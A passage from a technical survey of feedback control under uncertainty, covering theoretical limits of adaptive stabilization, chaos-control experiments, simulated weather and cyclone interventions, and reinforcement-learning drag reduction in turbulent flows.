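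A rough calculation shows where the 4 comes from. Suppose that the disturbances are of size about 1 and always push the wrong way. An observation at state y(t−1) then determines θ to within about 1/y(t−1)^b. At the next state this error is multiplied by y(t)^b, so the controller misses its target by about (y(t)/y(t−1))^b. With b = 3, states of 1 and 10 are followed by 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹, 10⁹ and then 1. With b = 4 they are followed by 10⁴, 10¹² and 10³², and the growth never stops. Taking logarithms again gives a recurrence in which each value depends on the last increase. Its growth always reverses eventually if b is below 4, but no longer has to once b reaches 4.

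The case b = 3 counts as stable, although no real machine would survive an excursion to a billion times its normal range. Theorems of this type establish whether the state stays finite, and engineers usually need far more. Guo points out that there would be no limit without disturbances, because a single observation would give θ exactly.

The limit is sensitive to small changes in prior knowledge. It drops from 4 to 3 if the strength of the actuator is also unknown, so that the input enters as g·u with an unknown g. Li and Guo proved this for bounded disturbances, and *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) extended it to random disturbances and to sums of several powers. Liu's controller works in stages. Each stage begins with a fixed number of test pulses, each far larger than the last. The controller uses them to estimate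 how the response compares with the strength of the actuator. The stages get longer, so the pulses' effect on the long-run average shrinks to zero.

*Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) proves that when the power b is unknown, the limit is 3√3/2, or about 2.60, even if b can vary only within a tiny interval. For example, no single rule can stabilize every case with b between 3.00 and 3.01, although one can if b is either exactly 3.00 or exactly 3.01. At any one state, a slightly larger power with a slightly smaller multiplier produces the same response, so a single observation can't distinguish the two combinations. With a short list of candidates, the controller can presumably eliminate all but one, but with a continuous range some uncertainty always remains, and it matters more as the state grows.

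Guo reports that when there are many unknown multipliers, feedback generally fails if the highest power is above 1. Xie and Guo therefore consider only functions that grow no faster than linearly with the state.

### The time between measurements

These results apply to systems that change in discrete steps, but most physical systems change continuously, and a digital controller measures them at intervals. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + u, and the controller measures x every h seconds and holds its input u constant in between. The function f is unknown except that |f(x)| is at most L·|x| + c, where L is a rate, such as 10 per second.

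Xue and Guo showed in 2002 that a stabilizing controller exists if L·h is below log 4, or about 1.39, and that none exists if L·h is above 7.53. When L is 10 per second, control is possible if measurements are less than 139 milliseconds apart and impossible if they are more than 753 milliseconds apart. A deviation growing at the rate L quadruples in time (log 4)/L, so the guarantee covers systems whose deviations can grow less than fourfold between measurements.

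Later work has narrowed the gap. *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems* (Ren and Guo, 2005) lowered the upper figure to about 4.757, or 476 milliseconds in the example. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) obtained the same number as a special case of a more general theorem, and still cites log 4 as the guarantee. The question still appears to be open for intervals between 139 and 476 milliseconds.

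So frequent measurement can make up for ignorance of f, but how frequent it must be depends on how steep f is, and choosing the interval requires at least a rough idea of L. Frequent measurement also doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues describe a result of Xue and Guo for systems with faster than proportional growth and continual random disturbances, where sampled feedback can fail however short the interval is, even if the controller is given f.

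### Many dimensions

Describing a plasma or a flow takes far more than one number. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) gives the first version of Xie and Guo's theorem for states with several coordinates that all affect one another, more than two decades after the original. The equation is the same as before, except that the state, input and disturbance are now lists of d numbers and distances are measured in d dimensions.

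Liu treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses an input, and an opponent chooses the system's response, subject to the limit on steepness. One side must have a winning strategy at each steepness, and the threshold is where the advantage passes from the controller to the opponent. Liu proves that for large d the threshold is approximately

1 + (log d)/(2d).

The exact threshold is 2.91 in one dimension. In two dimensions it lies between 1.4 and 2.91, and a nearest-neighbour rule achieves 1.4. The threshold is above 1 in every dimension, but it is below 1.141 for d = 100 and below 1.020 for d = 1,000.

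The fall occurs because a space with many dimensions has room for many perpendicular directions. On a line, a state that stays within a range must eventually land near an earlier one, so the record of past responses becomes useful. In 1,000 dimensions, the worst-case function can send each new state in a direction nearly perpendicular to all the recent ones. The nearest earlier state is then about as far away as the starting point, and the recorded responses give almost no information about the present one. By the time no new directions are left, the state has grown so much that the oldest states are close to the starting point in comparison, and the function can reuse their directions.

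A slope of 1 is also the threshold below which the state stays bounded without feedback. If the system shrinks every deviation by 10% at each step and everything else adds at most 1, a deviation of 10 becomes at most 9 + 1 = 10, so a state that starts within 10 of its resting point stays within that range with no controller. In 1,000 dimensions, no rule works in every case once the slope reaches 1.02. Under worst-case ignorance, feedback therefore makes the difference between bounded and unbounded only for slopes between 1 and 1.02.

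This is the strongest theoretical argument that feedback alone could not control a large and completely unfamiliar system. But it applies to functions restricted only by the limit on steepness, in which every coordinate may depend on every other. Engineers usually know more than that about the systems they face.

### What known structure makes possible

*Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) gives an example in which structure keeps the limit on steepness from falling as the system grows. Every node in the network follows the same unknown function of one variable, has its own actuator, and passes its output to other nodes along links of known strength. The limit is (3/2 + √2) divided by the largest total strength, ignoring signs, of the links into any node. If this total is 1, a network of 1,000 nodes has the same limit as a single node, 2.91, whereas the limit for unstructured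 systems of that size is below 1.02. The difference arises because there is only one unknown function, so observing any node gives information about all the others.

Feedback can overcome even more ignorance when the system is linear. In *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback*, Shakouri, Heidema and van Waarde (2026) study a controller that must stabilize a linear system without knowing which member of a given set it is. They assume that the set is bounded and includes its boundary, and that someone who knew the equations of any system in it could stabilize that system. They prove that one controller then works for the whole set, in any number of dimensions and however steep the systems are.

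Their controller switches between feedback rules instead of estimating the equations. The designer divides the set into finitely many groups and, for each group, works out a feedback rule and a measure of deviation that should shrink by a stated amount at every step. The controller tries the first rule and moves on to the next if the deviation doesn't shrink as it should. For example, suppose that x(t+1) = 2x(t) + b·u(t), where b is the unknown direction of the actuator, either 1 or −1. Starting from x = 1, the controller tries u = −2x. If b is −1, the state jumps to 4 instead of going to 0. The controller then switches to u = 2x, which brings the state to 0 on the next step.

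While running, this controller has to store only two numbers, one identifying the rule in use and one giving the value that the deviation should not exceed at the next step. That is far less than a model of the system, but the designer had to work out the rules from the set of possible systems, so much of the knowledge was built in beforehand. The proof also assumes that there are no disturbances. A set of systems in many dimensions may need a very large number of rules, each of which could let the state grow before the controller rejects it. Shakouri and colleagues show that some sets require memory, because no rule that reacts only to the present state can stabilize every system in them.

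None of these theorems covers systems whose parts have their own aims. In *Feedback and Uncertainty*, a lecture to control engineers, Guo (2019) says that social and economic systems, for example, may fall outside the traditional framework for this reason.

### Few unstable directions

Real systems may also avoid Liu's limit because only a few kinds of deviation grow. In a system with 1,000 coordinates, nearly all disturbances can die out on their own. If only one direction is unstable, the controller has identified it, and the other directions don't feed back into it, the problem is close to the one-dimensional case. The experiments that control chaos with small nudges depend on there being few unstable directions.

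The *data-rate theorem* states how much measurement the unstable directions require. Several groups of control theorists, among them Nair and Evans and also Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of it around the early 2000s. It concerns a linear system whose equations the controller has, but whose state it learns only through a channel that carries R bits per step. If deviations in the unstable directions grow by factors a₁, a₂ and so on at each step, stabilization requires

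R > log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …,

and any rate above this sum is enough. Directions in which deviations shrink contribute nothing.

Suppose a system has one coordinate and doubles every deviation at each step. If the controller has located the state within an interval of width 1, the interval is 2 wide after a step. One bit from the sensor, indicating which half contains the state, brings the width back to 1. The uncertainty grows without limit if the sensor sends less than one bit per step on average, and can shrink if it sends more. A forecast of the chaotic doubling rule also loses accuracy at one bit per step.

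For a system with 1,000 coordinates, of which three are unstable with growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, the sum is 1 + 0.585 + 0.138, or about 1.72 bits per step. At 1,000 steps a second this is roughly 1,700 bits a second, a tiny rate for modern electronics. Even if all 1,000 deviations grew by 2% a step, a controller with the equations would need only about 29 bits per step. But Liu's theorem implies that with no information about the function, no rule could stabilize every system of that steepness, even with perfect measurements, because the obstacle is ignorance of how the system responds.

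### What a measurement is worth

Touchette and Lloyd found a related limit that applies to nonlinear systems as well. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they compare a controller that uses feedback with one that acts without looking, which engineers call open-loop control. They measure success by how much the controller reduces the entropy of the system's state, the same measure of variability that Conant and Ashby used. Their theorem is

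ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

ΔH(closed) is the reduction in entropy with feedback, and ΔH(open) is the greatest reduction possible without it. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's, which is the number of bits the controller has gathered about the system's state. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states that each bit gathered can improve the reduction by at most one bit.

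Imagine a dial with eight equally likely positions and therefore three bits of entropy. The actuator can turn the dial by any number of positions. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the entropy, because all eight positions remain equally likely however it turns the dial. If a sensor reports only which half the dial is in, the controller can turn it by four positions whenever it is in the upper half. The dial then always ends up in one of the four lower positions, so the entropy has fallen by one bit, the most that one bit of information allows. A sensor that reported the exact position would let the controller remove all three bits.

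If the actuator could instead set the dial to zero from any position, the open-loop reduction would already be three bits and the sensor would add nothing. Control can also succeed without a model, a prediction or even an observation when the actuator is powerful enough to override whatever the system was doing. Few actuators can do this to a plasma or an economy.

The theorem has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. First, it measures control by entropy, so a dial that always ends up in the wrong place scores as well as one that always ends up in the right place. Second, it covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the many-step version as very weak, because it leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the present action. The nearest-neighbour controller relies on that connection when it looks up what happened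 the last time the system was in a similar state.

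## Experiments on chaotic systems

A chaotic system amplifies small errors, so nobody can forecast it for long. It also amplifies small pushes, so a controller that pushes at the right moment can get a large effect from a weak actuator. *Controlling chaos*, in Physics Today, reports that by the 1990s researchers had come to see chaos as an advantage in many situations.

Chaotic motion helps the controller in another way. The path never repeats, but it keeps passing close to orbits that would repeat forever if the system were exactly on them. These orbits are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from one and later passes near another. A controller can choose an orbit, wait until the system comes close, and hold it there with small corrections.

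### Three local numbers

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, turned this observation into a method. The logistic map, a standard toy example of chaos, shows how it works. Its rule is

x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n)),

and with r = 3.9 the values wander chaotically between 0 and 1. One value repeats at every step, because x = 3.9·x·(1 − x) has the solution x = 1 − 1/3.9, or 0.7436. Near this fixed point, each step multiplies a deviation by the slope of the curve, 3.9·(1 − 2·0.7436) = −1.9. The next value lands on the other side of the fixed point and almost twice as far away. A deviation of 0.01 becomes −0.019, then 0.035, −0.072 and 0.117.

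Suppose that the controller can change r slightly at each step. Raising r by δ raises the next value by about 0.7436·(1 − 0.7436)·δ, or 0.19·δ. If the present deviation is d, the next one is therefore about

−1.9·d + 0.19·δ.

This is zero when δ is about 10·d, so the controller raises r by about 0.10 for one step to cancel a deviation of 0.01. Under the exact equation, a deviation of −0.0009 remains because the curve isn't quite straight. The controller then lowers r by 0.009, and the deviation shrinks to less than 0.00001. Without noise, holding the system there requires almost no further change to r.

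If r may change by at most 0.1, the controller must wait until x is within 0.01 of the fixed point before it can act. At r = 4, where the long-run distribution of x has an exact formula, x comes that close to the corresponding fixed point about once in 68 steps, and the wait at r = 3.9 should be of the same order. Halving the permitted change in r doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues treat this waiting time and the effect of noise as the main practical issues. A large enough disturbance pushes x out of the range where the controller can act, and the controller has to wait again.

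The method needs the fixed point, the slope of −1.9 and the sensitivity of 0.19, all of which an engineer can measure without having the equation. The engineer can locate the fixed point by finding successive readings that are nearly equal, get the slope by fitting a straight line to nearby readings, and get the sensitivity from a second recording with a slightly different r. If only one variable of a larger system can be measured, its earlier readings can stand in for the other variables.

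These numbers form a small explicit model, since they predict the next value after any small nudge. But the model holds only near 0.7436 and predicts only one step ahead, so the prediction horizon of the chaotic system doesn't matter. The model can also be quite inaccurate, because the deviation still shrinks if the controller sets the nudge by multiplying the deviation by any factor between about 5 and 15, instead of by 10.

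The method can work with small changes to r only because 0.7436 is already a fixed point of the system. To hold x at 0.6 instead, the controller would have to keep r at 2.5 permanently, since 2.5·0.6·0.4 = 0.6. That is a large change, and the system is no longer chaotic at r = 2.5.

In systems with more variables, the engineer usually records the state once per cycle. Near the chosen orbit, deviations grow in some directions and shrink in others. The controller nudges the system so that its next recorded state lies along a shrinking direction, and the remaining deviation then dies out on its own. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to higher-dimensional systems and to a wider choice of feedback rules.

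In very fast systems, a cycle may end before the electronics have measured the state and applied the nudge. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with this by calculating the nudge one or more cycles in advance. This makes the control more sensitive to measurement error, which in the logistic example would grow by a factor of 1.9 for each additional cycle.

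### Feedback from one period earlier

The Lithuanian physicist Kęstutis Pyragas proposed a method in 1992 that requires even less information. The controller compares the present reading y with the reading one period earlier and applies a force proportional to the difference:

F(t) = K·[y(t − τ) − y(t)],

where τ is the period of the desired orbit. On the orbit the two readings are equal and the force is zero. The controller doesn't need to know where the orbit is, and the engineer can find a suitable K by trial.

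The period of the logistic map's fixed point is one step, so the controller changes r in proportion to the latest change in x. With a factor of three, small deviations shrink by about a quarter per step on average. Any factor between about 2.4 and 5.2 works. This method is slower than that of Ott and colleagues, which removes nearly the whole deviation in one step, but it doesn't require knowing the fixed point or the slope.

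This simplicity limits what the method can control. In one-variable maps like this one, delayed feedback fails for every K if deviations grow without changing sides, for example by doubling at each step, or if they change sides and more than triple at each step. Hiroyuki Nakajima showed in 1997 that a version of the first restriction applies to many continuous systems, though Bernold Fiedler and colleagues published a counterexample in 2007 for systems without an external periodic drive. If two orbits have the same period, the engineer also can't use it to choose between them.

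### A metal ribbon and a rabbit's heart

William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano carried out the first physical demonstration in 1990. They clamped a thin ribbon of magnetic alloy upright at its base. The ribbon's stiffness depends on the surrounding magnetic field, and an oscillating field made the ribbon bend and sway chaotically. A sensor recorded its position once per cycle of the field. They plotted each reading against the one before and used the plot to get the numbers needed for the Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method. They then controlled the ribbon by making small changes to the steady part of the field. They could hold it on an orbit that repeated every cycle or one that repeated every two cycles, and switch between them at will. They kept control for about 200,000 cycles, over more than two days, without using equations for the ribbon.

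Alan Garfinkel, Spano, Ditto and James Weiss applied a related method to living tissue in 1992. They gave a piece of rabbit heart a drug that made it beat irregularly. A computer plotted each interval between beats against the previous one, found the unstable fixed point, and timed electrical pulses to bring the next point close to a shrinking direction. The computer could only shorten intervals, because a pulse can trigger a beat early but can't delay one. The beating became regular in 8 of 11 attempts.

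It is less certain that the heart tissue was chaotic. David Christini and James Collins showed in 1995 that the same kind of control could regularise a model neuron whose irregularity came from noise rather than chaos. Successful control therefore does not establish that a system is chaotic, although the distinction matters little to someone who only wants a steady rhythm.

These experiments are strong evidence that people can control a real chaotic system without equations for it. But both systems were easier to control than their physical complexity suggests. The ribbon contains a vast number of atoms and the tissue a great many cells, yet a plot of each reading against the previous one was enough to find the correction. The method would have needed far more data if many independent deviations had been growing at once.

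### Steering simulated weather

The atmosphere is a much larger chaotic system, and meteorologists have asked whether small interventions could steer it too. Miyoshi and Sun tested the idea in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022), using three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. The system's state circles in one of two "wings" and switches to the other at irregular intervals. The goal was to keep it in one wing.

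One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller could not see its true state. A circuit of one wing took about 75 steps, and the controller received readings of all three variables every eight steps. The readings had a typical error of 1.41, but by combining them with its forecast, the controller estimated the state to within about 0.32. It then ran three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any of them switched wings, it took the difference between a forecast that switched and one that stayed, scaled it down to a fixed small size, and used it as a nudge at each of the next seven steps.

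Miyoshi and Sun ran each setting 40 times for 8,000 steps, or just over 100 circuits. With forecasts four circuits long, nudges slightly larger than 0.04 were effective even when they changed only one of two suitable variables. Nudges of this size are about 3% of the measurement error and an eighth of the error in the estimated state. Randomly chosen nudges were ineffective. Even when control succeeded, many nudges did not prevent the predicted switch on their own, but leaving them out made control much worse because their effects accumulated.

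This controller depends heavily on forecasting. It rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than 2.5 circuits, presumably because a switch takes about 2.3 circuits on average to develop. Tiny nudges also need time to grow. The Lorenz system's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per 100 steps, so a small difference grows roughly fifteenfold over four circuits. An estimation error of 0.32 would grow to about 5 in that time, still small compared with the attractor's width of about 40. The forecast therefore has to be long enough for a nudge to matter but short enough to remain accurate. The controller's forecasts also used the same equations as the simulated nature, an advantage no weather service has.

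In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger toy atmosphere, this time with only some of the variables observed. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds a programme seeking ways to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. One of the programme's projects compared Miyoshi and Sun's method with model predictive control, which uses a model to calculate the best sequence of actions and recalculates it as new readings arrive. According to JST's *Progress Report*, the comparison showed that their method has inherent limits because it relies on its prediction window.

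In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) moved to a realistic weather model with about 8 million grid cells. They simulated an idealised cyclone over an area 2,000 kilometres square and let the controller remove water vapour near the sea surface. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Every hour, the controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts and used the differences between them to find where drier air would raise the pressure most.

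The controller weakened the storm in five of six tests, which differed in how tightly it concentrated its interventions. It failed only when they were most concentrated. The useful places to intervene were about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre, and the area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier proposal to cool the ocean would have required about 100,000 square kilometres.

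This intervention was still far larger than a butterfly's wingbeat. The controller removed about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air, which Sawada and colleagues equate to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%, and it had to keep moving the treated area. It also had much denser measurements than are available for any real storm, and its forecasts again came from the same model as the storm. Sawada and colleagues did not measure the method's success rate over repeated trials, and they say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable. Attempts to control real storms have a poor record. In the American Project STORMFURY, which began in 1962, aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide, but researchers could not confirm a robust effect.

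JST's *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains to govern intense-rain-induced disasters* (2026) describes three hurdles for weather control: finding an intervention that works, keeping it within human means, and computing it before the rain arrives. The last is already difficult in small examples. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) tested 3,880 changes to an idealised storm, in a model that left out turbulence and radiation. Each simulation took four seconds, so the full set took about four hours. Large interventions can also take a simulator outside the conditions it can handle. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), they sometimes made a simulation of real weather conditions fail.

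Researchers have tried to reduce the computation required by replacing the physical simulation with a forecasting model learned from data, as in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). An intervention found this way may work only in the learned model, because it exploits an error in that model.

### Policies learned from recordings

Emonds and Koppe (2026), in *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings*, trained controllers for Lorenz systems from recordings of uncontrolled motion. They fitted one neural network to a family of related systems, using a few extra numbers to describe each system, and then trained policies by reinforcement learning entirely inside that network. Here too, policies could exploit errors in the network's reconstruction of a system, but sharing parameters across the family limited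 how far they could do so.

Emonds and Koppe tested these policies on the true Lorenz equations. The policies earned a higher average reward than a planner that used the same learned model and replanned at every step, and they performed about as well as methods that had learned from interventions. They also worked on Lorenz systems not used in policy training, once the researchers had fitted the few extra numbers to a recording of each system.

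The recordings contained no interventions, so they could not show how an actuator would affect the system. Learning that takes an experiment or prior knowledge. Emonds and Koppe had to assume that an action adds directly to the state. Xie and Guo's nearest-neighbour controller needed a similar assumption, that an input of 1 moves the next state by 1.

Learning to predict can also help with control. Hjikakou, Cardenas Cartagena and Sabatelli (2025), in *On the Generalisation of Koopman Representations for Chaotic System Control*, trained a network to predict the next state of the Lorenz system. They then froze it and trained a small addition to estimate the least effort needed to keep the system in a region around one wing of its attractor. Letting the whole network adapt to the second task did not improve the results. They did not run a controller, so the experiment tested only whether the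 network had learned information that control would need.

### Fewer sensors with a model

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is a harder test, because its chaos extends over space as well as time. It describes flame fronts and thin liquid films, among other things, and researchers often use it as a stepping stone to turbulence. With u for the velocity at position x on a ring, and f for the push from the actuators, it is

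∂u/∂t = −∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ − u·∂u/∂x + f.

The first term on the right makes long waves grow, the second damps short ripples, and the third transfers energy between them. The usual goal is to hold u at zero everywhere, a state that satisfies the equation without any push but is unstable.

In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) simulated a ring of length 22 with 64 grid points and eight actuators. A model-free agent stabilized it with eight or more sensors but failed with fewer. Even when the agent observed all 64 points, 10% noise badly disrupted its training, but 5% noise did not. Readings every five or ten steps worked as well as readings at every step, but performance fell when they were more than 20 steps apart. Small errors in this system take about 500 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7.

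Ozan and colleagues then gave the same learning algorithm a model that ran alongside the system and kept only 16 of the 64 wave components. The controller ran 50 copies of the model, corrected them whenever readings arrived, and based each action on their average. With readings every ten steps and 10% noise, it did about as well with three sensors as the model-free agent did with 64 perfect ones. A neural network trained on simulations with random pushes worked equally well in place of the model's simplified equations.

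An explicit model helped a great deal when sensors were few and noisy. But the model-free agent in this comparison used only the latest readings, whereas the model also carried information forward from earlier ones. Nayebi proved that an agent with partial observations needs memory, so some of the improvement may have come from memory rather than prediction. A fairer test would use a model-free agent with a good memory. The neural network also had to learn from recordings of all 64 points, which an engineer with three sensors would not have.

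The number of actuators increased with the length of the ring. Near the calm state, a wave that repeats l times around a ring of length L grows only if l is less than L/2π. Each such wave can sit in two independent positions, so it counts as two unstable directions. The results of Ozan and colleagues for longer rings follow this count closely:

| Ring length | Unstable directions of the calm state | Actuators required |
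|---|---|---|
| 28 | 8 | 9 |
| 36 | 10 | 12 |
| 63 | 18, plus 2 on the borderline | 21 |

The longest ring also required more sensors and 200 copies of the model instead of 50. This fits the theoretical result that the difficulty depends on the number of unstable directions. It also suggests that methods that work here could need many more sensors and model copies in systems with thousands of them.

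### Changed parameters and prescribed patterns

A controller trained for one version of a system may fail when the system changes. In *hyperFastRL*, Sapkota and San (2026) trained a single policy to control a ring of length 22 with an added wave-shaped force of varying strength. The policy took the state of the whole ring and the strength of the force as input, and controlled eight actuators. They trained it for 7.5 million steps, using 1,024 parallel simulations. One training run with the simplest of three network designs took 39 minutes on H100 graphics processors.

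The training strengths ran from −0.225 to 0.225. Sapkota and San tried one new value inside this range and one slightly outside it, at −0.25. All three designs suppressed the chaos at both values, but one scored much worse in its weakest tests. Sapkota and San acknowledge that this is mild extrapolation and they have yet to compare the policy with model predictive control or with a controller that adapts while it runs.

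The policy was given the correct strength of the force, which an engineer might not know. *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with perfect measurements and correct parameters, then tested them with noisy measurements and wrong parameters. Combining several policies made control more robust than other reinforcement learning methods did. *CINOC* (Zanotta, Roy Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) trained one local rule for all the actuators to share, and the rule kept working when many more actuators were added or when some failed. Although the finished rule acts on local observations, training it required a full model, because the method differentiated through the program that solves the equations to calculate how each action would change the outcome.

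Sapkota and San also gave their policy a target that the equation would not maintain by itself, a fixed pattern made of four cosine waves. The policy approximately reproduced the pattern, but only by applying force continuously. Eight actuators spaced around a simulated ring can supply that force, but no existing actuator could hold the atmosphere in a chosen weather pattern.

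## Learned control of flows and of balloons in the wind

The air around a car or a wing is a far larger chaotic system than a ring with eight actuators. The Navier–Stokes equations have described its motion since the nineteenth century, but nobody can solve them fast enough to use the solutions to choose actions. Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025), in *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, trained agents on a simulated patch of turbulent flow over a wall. In air moving at about 16 metres a second, the patch would measure 7 by 2 millimetres, and each training episode would last about a fortieth of a second. One episode took four desktop processors about an hour.

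The computation needed to simulate a flow rises steeply with its *Reynolds number*, the flow's speed times its size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. At three times the Reynolds number, Beneitez and colleagues needed 64 times as many numbers to describe the flow in a channel of the same shape, and time steps a fifth as long. Sapkota and San identify the computation required for simulation as the main practical bottleneck in training flow-control agents. Cars and wings carry sensors only on their surfaces, so a controller gets no readings from most of the air it acts on.

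Controlling a flow is in one respect easier than controlling the systems in the chaos experiments, which had to be held on a chosen orbit or at rest. A flow controller usually only has to lower the average drag. The flow can stay turbulent, so the controller doesn't need enough actuators to cancel every growing disturbance.

### How a flow agent learns

Typically, a neural network receives pressure or velocity readings and sets the strength of air jets, the angle of flaps or the speed of small rotating cylinders. The reward rises as drag falls, often with a deduction for the energy the actuators use. Each trial, or episode, lasts for a fixed period.

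Jean Rabault and colleagues published an influential early example in 2019. They simulated a two-dimensional flow past a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 100, where vortices peel off the two sides in a regular rhythm. The agent controlled two jets on the cylinder and cut drag by about 8%. Once the flow had settled into a new rhythm, the jets moved only about 0.5% as much fluid as the stream hitting the cylinder. The experiment showed that the method works, but because this flow is regular rather than turbulent, it did not show that the method can control chaotic flows.

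Dixia Fan and colleagues moved the learning to hardware in 2020. They towed a cylinder through a water tank, with two small cylinders spinning behind it, and the agent chose how fast each one spun. After a few dozen automated tows, it had found a strategy about as good as the best one from a long series of planned experiments. The agent learned in turbulent flow without a simulator. They used simulations only afterwards, to check the results and understand why the strategy worked.

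### Simulated channels and a simple rule

Engineers already had a good hand-designed rule for turbulence near a wall. Much of the friction comes from small vortices that carry fast-moving fluid down to the wall. In 1994 Haecheon Choi, Parviz Moin and John Kim proposed *opposition control*, which blows fluid out of the wall wherever the flow above is moving towards it, and sucks fluid in wherever the flow is moving away:

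v(wall) = −v(sensor plane),

where v is the velocity away from the wall. The sensor plane is very close to the wall, about 0.2 millimetres above it in the air flow described earlier. The rule makes no forecast, though its inventors had to understand the vortices to think of it.

Zhou, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Reinforcement-learning-based control of turbulent channel flows at high Reynolds numbers*, compared this rule with model-free agents at three Reynolds numbers, defined using friction at the wall. The agents received the velocity along the channel in the same sensor plane. The table gives results for the agents allowed the strongest blowing and suction. The net saving is the drag reduction minus the power used for actuation.

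| Friction Reynolds number | Drag reduction, agent / opposition | Power saved per unit spent, agent / opposition | Net saving, agent / opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 35.6% / 24.0% | 26.3 / 27.3 | 34% / 23% |
| 550 | 30.4% / 22.0% | 13.5 / 11.4 | 28% / 20% |
| 1,000 | 27.7% / 18.5% | 4.7 / 9.2 | 22% / 16% |

The agents were clearly better, but much of their advantage came from stronger actuation. With actuation limited to a third of that strength, they cut drag by 24.9%, 20.8% and 21.6%, about the same as opposition control at the two lower Reynolds numbers and slightly better at the highest. Both methods became less effective at higher Reynolds numbers, where large eddies farther from the wall disturb the layer the actuators can influence. The power figures leave out losses inside real actuators.

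Each agent trained for only 20 episodes, but each episode supplied data from thousands of points on the wall. The policy trained at 1,000 also worked at 550, where it cut drag by 28.9%, compared with 30.4% for the policy trained at 550.

Beneitez and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the choice of reward. An agent rewarded directly for lower drag had a net energy saving of 25.9%, compared with 22.7% for opposition control. Their best agent reached 30.6% with a less direct reward. They trained a network to predict the flow a very short time ahead, measured how much each point mattered to the prediction, and rewarded the agent for making the flow less dependent on the influential points. This agent used half as much power as the directly rewarded one and cut drag slightly more.

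The learning algorithm was model-free, but a predictive model had shaped its reward. The finished policy doesn't use that model. It reads two velocities above each actuator and applies the same rule everywhere on the wall. This resembles the network in Li and Shi's theorem, where all nodes share one unknown function.

The same policies gave mixed results in other flows. At a friction Reynolds number of 550, every agent beat opposition control without retraining. In a boundary layer, the flow that develops along a flat plate, opposition control beat every agent except the best one. That agent cut drag by 32%, compared with about 15% for opposition control and 8% for the agent trained directly on drag. A hand-designed rule based on the physics may therefore transfer better than a policy that scored well in the flow it was trained on.

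All these controllers need velocities from inside the flow, which are hard to measure on a real vehicle. A neural network can estimate them from readings at the wall, but good estimates on recorded data don't guarantee good control. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) describes one such estimator that became unstable when used for opposition control, and presents a way to stabilise it. The instability probably arose because the controller changes the flow, so the estimator receives readings unlike those it learned from.

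### A comparison with predictive control

*Physics-informed Neural-operator Predictive Control for Drag Reduction in Turbulent Flows* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of controller on the same simulated channels: opposition control, predictive control that used the full equations as its model and had access to the state of the whole flow, a model-free agent, and a model-based agent. The model-based agent learned to predict the flow and trained its policy on those predictions. That policy needed only pressure readings from the wall.

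The table shows the drag reductions. The Reynolds numbers here use the average flow speed, and 3,000 corresponds to a friction Reynolds number of about 178.

| Agents trained at | All tested at | Opposition | Predictive control | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 17.4% | 40.3% | 33.1% | 42.1% |
| 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 15,000 | 12,000 | 15.2% | 30.2% | 31.4% | 40.3% |
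| 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 | 15,000 | 15.8% | 30.5% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 to 15,000 | 14.1% | 29.4% | 14.6% | 39.0% |

The model-free agent did about as well as predictive control after training at several speeds. When trained only at the lowest speed, it did no better than opposition control at higher speeds, while the model-based agent lost very little performance.

This is evidence that a model helps in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show how much. The two agents also had different network designs, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model-free agent's design handled changes in scale badly. Adding the flow equations to the model's training improved drag reduction by at most 2.2%, so the equations explain little of the gap. Each result comes from only three runs. Opposition control did worse here than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues at nearly the same Reynolds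 number, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable.

Beneitez and colleagues trained model-free policies that still worked at three times the Reynolds number used in training. They expressed the sensor height, actuation strength and timing in units based on friction at the wall, because turbulence near a wall looks similar in those units at different speeds. Knowing how a flow scales may partly substitute for a predictive model.

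### Learning in wind tunnels

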